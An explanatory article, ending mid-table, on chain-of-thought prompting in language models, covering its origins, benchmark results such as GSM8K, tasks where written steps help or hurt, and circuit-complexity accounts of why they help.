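# Chain-of-thought prompting and chain-of-X methods: what step-by-step reasoning changes in language models

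## What is chain-of-thought prompting?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before its final answer. An answer without written steps before it is called a direct answer. Researchers at Google introduced the method in January 2022. They changed only the prompt, the text a user gives the model, by adding a few worked examples whose layout the model imitated. The method had a large effect on arithmetic problems with several steps. Other researchers soon developed chain-of-X methods, which replace the thoughts in the chain with something else, such as program code, retrieved facts or checks on earlier steps. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains without any special prompt.

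### How a written step feeds the next one

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its basic task is to continue a text. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes this task as estimating the probability p(x_t | x_1, x_2, …, x_{t−1}), which is how likely each candidate token is at position t, given the tokens at positions 1 to t−1. The network computes this estimate in one run through all its layers, called a forward pass, which yields one new token. The surrounding software appends the token to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 passes, and the input to the last pass includes the whole prompt and the first 199 tokens of the reply.

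The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation, however hard the question is. A model that starts its reply with the answer must work it out more or less in one pass. Writing out steps lets the model spread the work over more passes. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 is part of the text, and later passes can use it without working it out again.

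Chain-of-thought prompting does not alter the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change while it answers. Whatever the model picks up from one prompt is lost unless someone copies the text into the next. The context window, the longest text that the model can take in, also limits the length of a chain.

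### Rationales and scratchpads

The idea of writing the steps before the answer is older than the name "chain-of-thought prompting". In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, or written derivation. They trained a network to produce the rationale first and then choose an option. They argued that questions and answers alone leave far too many possible calculations to search through, and that the rationale narrows the search. Standard networks did no better than guessing on these problems, and the new network doubled the baseline's accuracy.

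Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to large language models in *Show Your Work*. They pointed out that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it answers, and most explanations of why step-by-step reasoning helps still rest on this point. They therefore had the model write intermediate results in a stretch of text called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, it writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They trained models on adding numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. The models failed completely on these longer sums without a scratchpad, but improved steadily with model size when they used one.

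A smaller result in the same paper is essentially chain-of-thought prompting, though in a rigid notation and on one narrow task. Given only four examples in the prompt and no extra training, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of a set of polynomials correctly when it answered directly, and 20.1% when the examples included a scratchpad. A scratchpad and a chain of thought are both text that the model rereads, and they seem to differ in format. Hanada treats the basic idea as the same. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still separates the two, arguing that a scratchpad stores results for later reuse while a chain of thought just continues.

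### Eight worked examples

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote the reasoning steps in ordinary prose and put them in the prompt, without training the model further. They started from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples (exemplars) for the model to imitate, followed by the question to be solved. In their best-known exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The exemplar's answer in a standard prompt is just "The answer is 11," while a chain-of-thought prompt includes the steps first: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11.

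Both prompts then end with the same new question, which is how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the standard prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that the cafeteria started with 23 apples, that 23 − 20 = 3, and that 3 + 6 = 9, and it correctly answered 9. The prompts differ only in the exemplar's answer. Neither contains an instruction to reason; the model continued the pattern in the text.

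For the maths experiments, the authors wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them on four of the five test sets. The fifth set was multiple choice, and its four exemplars came from its own training data. The baseline was an ordinary few-shot prompt whose exemplars gave answers but no reasoning steps. The authors tested five model families (OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2), ranging from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. Decoding was greedy, meaning that the most probable token was always chosen, so each question got one chain and one answer.

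GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, was the hardest of the five sets. The largest PaLM model scored 18% on it with direct answers and 57% with chains of thought. An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* lists the scores for every model size, and a selection follows, in percent of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
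|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The previous record was 55%. It belonged to a GPT-3 that had gone through extra training on a large set of such problems, with a verifier, a second model that ranked its candidate solutions. Two points is a thin margin, and PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3. Still, PaLM got there with eight examples in a prompt. (The 58% that Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, report for PaLM includes the help of an external calculator.)

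These scores are out of date. Today's leading models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so it is little help in telling which of them is better. Some of their remaining errors are due to flaws in the test. A corrected version, which the experiments in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) use alongside the original, drops ambiguous or flawed problems and keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 in the test portion. Models may also have memorised answers, since the test is old and public. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a check on 1,000 new problems built to match GSM8K, on which some models scored up to 8 points lower and the leading families lost little or nothing.

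### Model size and number of steps

Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and they often scored lower than when they answered directly.

The paper's own results suggest that this figure is only approximate. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its GSM8K score. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, it went from 7.3% to 73.7%, and the 8-billion version rose from 4.2% to 15.8%. LaMDA, however, gained only eight points on GSM8K at 137 billion. The GPT-3 results don't show where the gains begin, because the paper tested nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion. It is safer to say that chain-of-thought prompting hurt most of these models below 10 billion parameters and began to help somewhere above that, at a point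 that varied with the model family and the task. The paper also notes that bigger models usually get more training computation, so parameter count may not be the cause.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examines 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to see how increasing the model's size helps. The model misunderstood the problem in 20 of them, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The 540-billion-parameter model corrected a good part of the errors of every type. For example, one problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion model converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Models with fewer than 62 billion parameters had more basic problems, such as weak arithmetic, repetition, and failing to reach an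 answer.

The number of steps in the problem mattered as much as the size of the model. On SingleOp, a set of one-operation problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-3 dropped from 90.9% to 88.8% with it. On the multi-step problems in MultiArith, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. Both models had little room to improve on SingleOp, but the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had more, and its score there still rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%, compared with a rise from 7.6% to 44.9% on MultiArith.

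The choice of exemplars did not matter very much for arithmetic. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with the first set of chains. When two other co-authors wrote their own chains for the same questions, it scored 15.5% and 17.6%. Exemplars by crowd workers with no background in machine learning gave about 12.6%. Control prompts that replaced the steps with dots brought no gain. The wording mattered more on some other tasks. On a task about coin flips, the score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the chains. In a trial run on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write any chain that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

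Wei and colleagues also checked whether the steps made sense. Of 50 LaMDA solutions with the right final answer, all but one or two were sound (the main text lists two exceptions, the appendix one). Of 50 with a wrong answer, 46% had only a minor error, such as a miscalculation or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. They cautioned that a chain is not guaranteed to be correct and left open whether the network is really "reasoning".

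### An instruction in place of examples

Exemplars take work to write, and they tie a prompt to one kind of problem. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a single instruction in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their method, zero-shot CoT, runs the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step." as the start of the answer, and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a small program extracts the first number from the completion. Few-shot CoT doesn't need the second run because its exemplars already show the model how to end its answer.

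With text-davinci-002, the largest version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used, the instruction raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. Direct answers did slightly better, at 12.5% and 22.7%, when the prompt ended with the plainer "The answer is", but the gain from the instruction was still large. Eight exemplars with chains reached 48.7% and 93.0%, while eight with bare answers reached only 15.6% and 33.8%. So a single sentence that drew out steps raised accuracy far more than eight examples without them. As with exemplars that included chains, the instruction did not help small models.

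Kojima and colleagues then tried 16 different openings on MultiArith. Some of them:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| The first line above, with a request for a wrong answer added | 18.7 |
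| No added text | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Irrelevant text did not improve scores, so the gain does not come from adding just any words to the prompt. Scores for the openings that encouraged reasoning varied by more than 30 points. "First," scored only about a point below the best opening, even though it does not mention thinking. It makes a list of steps the natural way to continue, which is probably what the successful openings have in common. The comparison covers one model and one set of problems, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Two other researchers, Reynolds and McDonell, had already proposed a similar phrase in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure it across tasks. It scored 72.2% in this test.

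The same instruction can be used for every kind of question, but it does not help on all of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. But exemplars from one task work poorly on another. When Kojima and colleagues placed CommonsenseQA exemplars before MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% for the instruction alone. With zero-shot CoT, the model sometimes reached the right answer but kept writing and ended on a wrong one, and sometimes it only restated the question.

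Three years later, in February 2025, Hanada could still easily show the contrast between direct answers and written steps in ChatGPT, using a small puzzle. If 5 apples cost $15, and someone buys 6 apples and 2 oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back, how much does an orange cost? When told to leave out the reasoning, ChatGPT answered $5. When told to explain, it worked out that apples cost $3 each, so six cost $18, which left $12 of the $30 spent for the two oranges, and it correctly answered $6. This is only one exchange of each kind, so it only illustrates the contrast. Hanada also gave the puzzle to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, without telling it to explain or to leave out the reasoning. It wrote out the steps anyway, went over them again with algebra, and answered $6.

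## On which tasks does writing out steps help?

Writing out steps helps most with mathematics, formal logic and other problems that a model can solve by applying fixed rules to symbols. On most other questions it makes little difference, and on a few kinds of task it lowers accuracy a lot. There were signs of this in the early experiments. The instruction that more than quadrupled GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by four points. The most thorough evidence comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), whose paper *To CoT or not to CoT?* pools published results and adds new tests.

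### Published results

"To CoT or not to CoT?" started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought (CoT) at least twice. Of these, 110 compared CoT with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The analysis left out methods that run the model several times per question or give it outside tools. If a paper had tried several prompts, the analysis used the best CoT prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. It sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without considering the scores, so that a task wouldn't be called "symbolic" because steps had helped on it.

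CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, which include commonsense, reading comprehension, text classification and translation, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

Sprague and colleagues then looked at the ten largest gains outside the three leading categories and found that several involved a hidden calculation. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult tasks, one of which looks like a test of spatial reasoning but is solved by counting steps. A few gains didn't fit this explanation, including one on rating the quality of dialogues. The explanation also came after the results were in, so it carries less weight than the averages.

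### Fourteen models on 20 datasets

For their own tests, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies without exemplars, in percent:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
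| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |

"Soft reasoning" means questions in ordinary language that require more than a simple inference, such as short murder mysteries. Some gains were far larger than the averages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. Adding exemplars changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which datasets benefited.

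Writing out steps sometimes helps outside mathematics and logic. In the first three rows of the table, 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a statistically significant gain. Ten of these were on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to need several steps. Another 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

The gains on MMLU also came largely from mathematics. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. But in their breakdown by model, that share ranges from 9.8% for Llama 2 to 100% for the smaller Qwen 2, with a median of about 62%. For GPT-4o, these questions supplied 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained, though they made up only a tenth of the exam. On MMLU Pro, which has far more mathematics, the median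 share is about 89%. Because the equals sign often appears only in the model's response, it is more useful for explaining a gain afterwards than for predicting whether writing out steps will help.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model can get a word problem wrong by setting up the wrong calculation or by making a mistake in the right one. To find out where the steps help, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The plan was a formal version of the problem, written as a short Python program for mathematics or as logical formulas for logic. Suppose Courtney says there were 48 people at a party, but she has overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

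They compared five settings. Two were the usual ones, a direct answer and a chain of thought. In the other three, the model first wrote a plan. It then either answered at once, worked through the plan step by step, or left the plan to an external solver. The solver was a Python interpreter for mathematics, which makes this setting a form of program-aided solving, and an automated theorem prover for logic. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percent:

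| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

GSM8K-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO test logic.

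On GSM8K, having a plan added only three points to accuracy, while working through it in steps added more than 50. The steps therefore helped with the model's main difficulty, which was carrying out the calculation. The pattern is less clear in logic. On the ContextHub problems, a plan alone gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama most of the improvement, raising its accuracy from 23.0% to 55.8%, compared with 73.0% with a chain of thought.

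Sprague and colleagues call CoT "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. A model can write steps for any question, whereas a solver needs a formal specification that it can run, but the model makes mistakes that a solver would not. On GSM8K-Hard, the solver beat CoT by 18 to 26 points for all four models in the detailed results, and it won most of the ContextHub comparisons. On ordinary GSM8K, it beat CoT for only one of the four, probably because the numbers are small enough for the models to handle. On FOLIO, the solver lost to CoT for all four, in large part because the theorem prover could not run many of the models' plans. It failed to run 17% of the larger Llama's plans and 47% of Mistral 7B's, and the scoring replaced each of these with a random guess.

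### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

People do worse on some tasks when they try to reason in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this to look for tasks on which CoT would hurt language models. They expected CoT to lower performance if deliberation makes people worse at the task and the reason for this also applies to a model. Of the six tasks they took from psychology, three met both conditions and three met only the first.

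Writing out steps made most of the models tested worse at judging whether a string of letters followed a hidden set of rules. Each model saw 15 valid strings and then judged a new one. The invalid strings differed from a valid one by a single letter. People can often tell such strings apart without being able to explain how, and trying to put the rules into words can make them worse at it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Of the other seven models tested with and without steps, six dropped by 2 to 9 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose slightly.

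The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is between two different models. On a sample of 440 strings, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o apparently scored 62.5% on the same sample, a drop of 31.5 points. This comparison is fairer because it uses the same model.

In the second task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures of people who all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with CoT. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%. The two weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without CoT, so their results are little evidence of its effect.

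In the third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the right group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could get a perfect score by remembering the answer for each colour. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Reasoning first also raised the number of passes from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

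*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, suggests that in such cases CoT leads a model to overcomplicate a problem it could have solved by intuition. The vehicle results suggest a more specific explanation, that GPT-4o applied a general rule instead of looking up the correct answers, which were already in its context. With CoT, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, which is what it would score by following the 80% rule.

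On the tasks that met only the first condition, writing out steps did not consistently lower performance. On spotting contradictions between two statements, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without steps, lost about five points with them on two of the three sets. On judging how far to fill a cup so that water reaches the rim at a given tilt, no model's score changed significantly. On choosing the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when the best one stood out clearly. Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on these three tasks in the 2024 version of their paper, but in the version published in 2025 they more accurately called the results mixed.

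A statistical test gives some support to Liu and colleagues' method of finding failures. On a conference poster, they compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues, and found significantly more drops in performance, and larger ones, in their own results. But six tasks is a small sample, and it takes judgement to decide whether the reason for a human failure also applies to a model.

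### Problems longer than the examples

Sprague and colleagues hardly tested planning, in which the answer is a sequence of actions. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) studied it using Blocksworld, a standard exercise in rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in sequence. The worked examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, and the test included stacks of up to 20.

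The prompts ranged from the most general to the most specific. Accuracy on 261 of these stacking problems, in percent:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Steps justifying each action, for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Steps of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
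| Steps for stacking from the table only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The results from Stechly and colleagues suggest that steps written for Blocksworld helped a good deal, while generic steps hardly helped. The paper concludes that only the most specific prompt came near the improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%, but its table shows that the general Blocksworld method took GPT-4 to 51.3% and did better than the narrow stacking prompt with Claude 3 Opus.

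Their finding about problem size is more solid. Under every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, although the procedure for stacking 20 blocks is the same as for three. They take this to mean that the model matches the pattern of the examples rather than learning the procedure. An ordinary planning program solved every problem they tried. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that models imitated the style of worked examples but often reached wrong solutions, and that in Blocksworld they lost track of where the blocks were.

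Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on longer versions of some tasks from earlier CoT papers. When the task was to keep track of a flipped coin, accuracy with the original kind of exemplars was perfect for up to four flips and stayed above 90% until about 31 flips. When the task was to join the last letters of a list of words, CoT raised overall accuracy from 10% to about 50%, but the benefit faded as the lists grew. On long lists, the model tended to produce the right letters in the wrong order or number.

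A third task was to simplify nested arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Stechly and colleagues tested whether models failed on long expressions because small errors built up. They gave five models all 118 one-step calculations that could occur, and every model got all of them right. They concluded that accumulating errors were not the cause. But a model simplifying a long expression must also pick out the innermost brackets and copy the rest correctly. The one-step calculations did not test these operations, where errors could also build up.

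### What counts as symbolic?

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely agreed formal system, such as arithmetic, first-order logic or a planning language. By this definition "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a question about where on a river one could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, because there is no agreed formal way to solve it. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. Their murder mysteries fall in between, because the rule that a murderer needs a motive, means and opportunity is formal, but deciding whether a character had a motive takes common sense.

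Some tasks that are symbolic by this definition gain little or nothing from written steps. FOLIO's problems are in ordinary language but translate into first-order logic, and CoT changed the four models' scores there by between −3 and +6 points. Blocksworld has exact rules, yet a bare instruction to think step by step made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues used letter strings from a formal grammar, and CoT made performance much worse. The model had to work out the rules of that task from examples, which it doesn't have to do in arithmetic.

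A formal system therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, because the model must also be able to tell what the next step should be. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) explicitly assumes this in its mathematical theory of CoT. The theory covers tasks such as logic, mathematics and programming, in which many questions lead to a limited set of valid answers and the model can recognise plausible next steps. It excludes creative writing, where almost anything could come next. Including this condition fits the results better than describing the tasks as "symbolic" alone, although the condition is harder to check in advance.

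### Was the comparison fair?

A chain of thought uses far more computation than a direct answer. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers to GSM8K questions began after about 28 characters when it answered directly and after more than 1,000 when it wrote out steps. They note that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers to several different prompts, but they did not run one. Equal computation could easily eliminate the 0.7-point difference they found outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic, but it seems unlikely to close a gap like the one between 18.5% and 85.4%.

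Many models write out steps even when told not to, which makes the gain from CoT look smaller than it is. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons between CoT and direct answers had done nothing to prevent this. They tested 36 models in two ways. In one, they asked for only the final answer. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped it after at most 16 tokens, which left no room to write out steps.

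The kind of direct answer used for comparison made a large difference to the measured gain from CoT. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models, ran with its built-in reasoning switched off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it gained only 2.7 points from CoT over the answers it gave on request, but 16.0 points over the forced answers. In about a fifth of all pairs among 29 smaller models, switching from one kind of direct answer to the other reversed which model gained more.

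This problem probably affects Sprague and colleagues' results less than those of most studies. They checked where the answer started in each response, and direct answers came almost immediately. The large gains they found in mathematics are therefore close to what a model loses when it cannot write steps. Someone who asks a current model for a quick answer may see a much smaller difference, because the model often works through the question anyway.

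### Newer models and other kinds of task

The contrast between mathematics and most other tasks also appears in newer models. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a broader test from 2025, OptimalThinkingBench, in which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games. The test also includes 72 domains where reasoning helped little or not at all, including simple factual questions.

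Much of the recent evidence compares a reasoning model with its long reasoning switched on and off. This differs slightly from adding an instruction to a prompt, because the model has been trained to use the steps. Even with that training, more reasoning does not always help. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without its thinking mode and 88.6% with it when the prompt contained four examples. Its score fell on recognising palindromes, a highly symbolic task. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference. The paper suggests that on tasks a model can already do, long reasoning makes the format of the answer vary, so part of the loss may come from how the model presents its answers.

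CoT also does poorly on image tasks, as the face task suggested. According to *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), it lowered average scores by 4.6% on locating things in a picture, by 3.3% on questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge, and by 4.8% on counting objects. Writing more text doesn't help with counting here because the difficult part is seeing the objects correctly, not the arithmetic.

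Results on everyday and social reasoning are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, extended thinking helped when a model had to look past the literal meaning of a remark to what the speaker wanted. It hurt on some trick questions and some questions about simple physics, where the model's first answer had been right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that models failed more often on questions about what other people believe or intend when they reasoned longer. This could be partly because models tend to write more on harder questions. But limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the failures.

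When a model can also use tools, reasoning may lead it to skip an action it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes several such failures. In one, a model did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never ran the code that would have given the right answer. In another, it reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching for it.

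## Why can a model solve more problems when it writes out steps?

Writing out steps may help for two main reasons. It may let a model carry out calculations that are too long for a single forward pass, and it may let the model connect facts that rarely appeared together in its training data. Researchers have proved a version of each explanation for simplified models. The first fits the finding that steps mostly help a model carry out a plan, and the second could also apply to questions that need no calculation.

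### Tracking five objects through a list of swaps

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer layer processes every token of the text in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer before it. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited amount of serial computation, where each step depends on the result of the previous one, before it produces a token.

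Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row. A model reads a list of swaps and has to give the final order. If it writes out the row after each swap, the work looks like this:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Places 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| Places 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

Each new row depends only on the row above it and the next swap. Computing it takes the same small amount of work however long the list is, and that work fits easily into a few passes.

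To answer directly, the model has to work out the effect of the whole list in one pass, but it doesn't have to take the swaps one at a time. The first two swaps together move the first object to fifth place, the second to first and the fifth to second, whichever objects are there. While one part of the network combines these two swaps, another part can combine the third and fourth. Each round of combining neighbours halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the list's length, but the number of layers is fixed. Nobody knows a method that handles lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds without an astronomically large network, and most theorists believe there is none.

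Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem in which each item in the list could be any rearrangement of the five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects. With a chain of thought that gave the arrangement after each item, even models with few layers learned the task.

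A chain also gives a model more to learn from during training, and that alone might explain the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements, one at each position in the input, without feeding the predictions back in. These models had the extra information but not the extra serial computation. They always did at least somewhat better than models that saw only final answers, but much worse than models that wrote chains. The same happened on two other problems that theorists believe to be serial, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit. A network can add numbers modulo 7 in parallel, and on that task shallow models handled inputs of moderate length without a chain, which helped mostly on longer inputs.

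### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists describe this limit with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length n, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n (for example, as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). The gates are AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. Multiplying two numbers and finding the median of a list are both in TC0.

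A larger class, NC1, allows the depth to grow as the logarithm of n, although each gate can take only two inputs. Tracking five objects is in NC1, because combining neighbouring swaps takes a logarithmic number of rounds. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC1, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in the class can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth method for such lists would therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

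Merrill and Sabharwal showed in earlier work that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits used for each number in the network grows only as the logarithm of the input length. This is realistic, because actual models use 16 or 32 bits per number for inputs of many thousands of tokens.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this limit to two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They did all arithmetic modulo a prime so that a fixed set of tokens could represent every number. Modulo 7, for example, 6 × 3 is 4. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 are different, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either task directly at every problem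 size, even if the width of its layers grows polynomially with that size.

A small transformer can solve the same tasks if it writes out the steps. Five layers are enough for arithmetic if each line of the chain carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression, and four are enough for the equations if the chain eliminates one variable at a time. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to "effective depth". Later passes through the model build on the tokens that earlier passes produced, so the total depth of the computation grows with the length of the chain.

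They also trained transformers on these two tasks and on two standard problems in which larger solutions build on smaller ones, such as finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another. Accuracy without a chain was mostly below 60%. With enough worked solutions to train on, models that wrote chains learned all four tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training.

### How the number of steps matters

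The most general results are in a paper by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They compared transformers with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. What a transformer can compute depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Number of steps | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
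|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most what a machine can do with a logarithmic amount of memory (the class L) |
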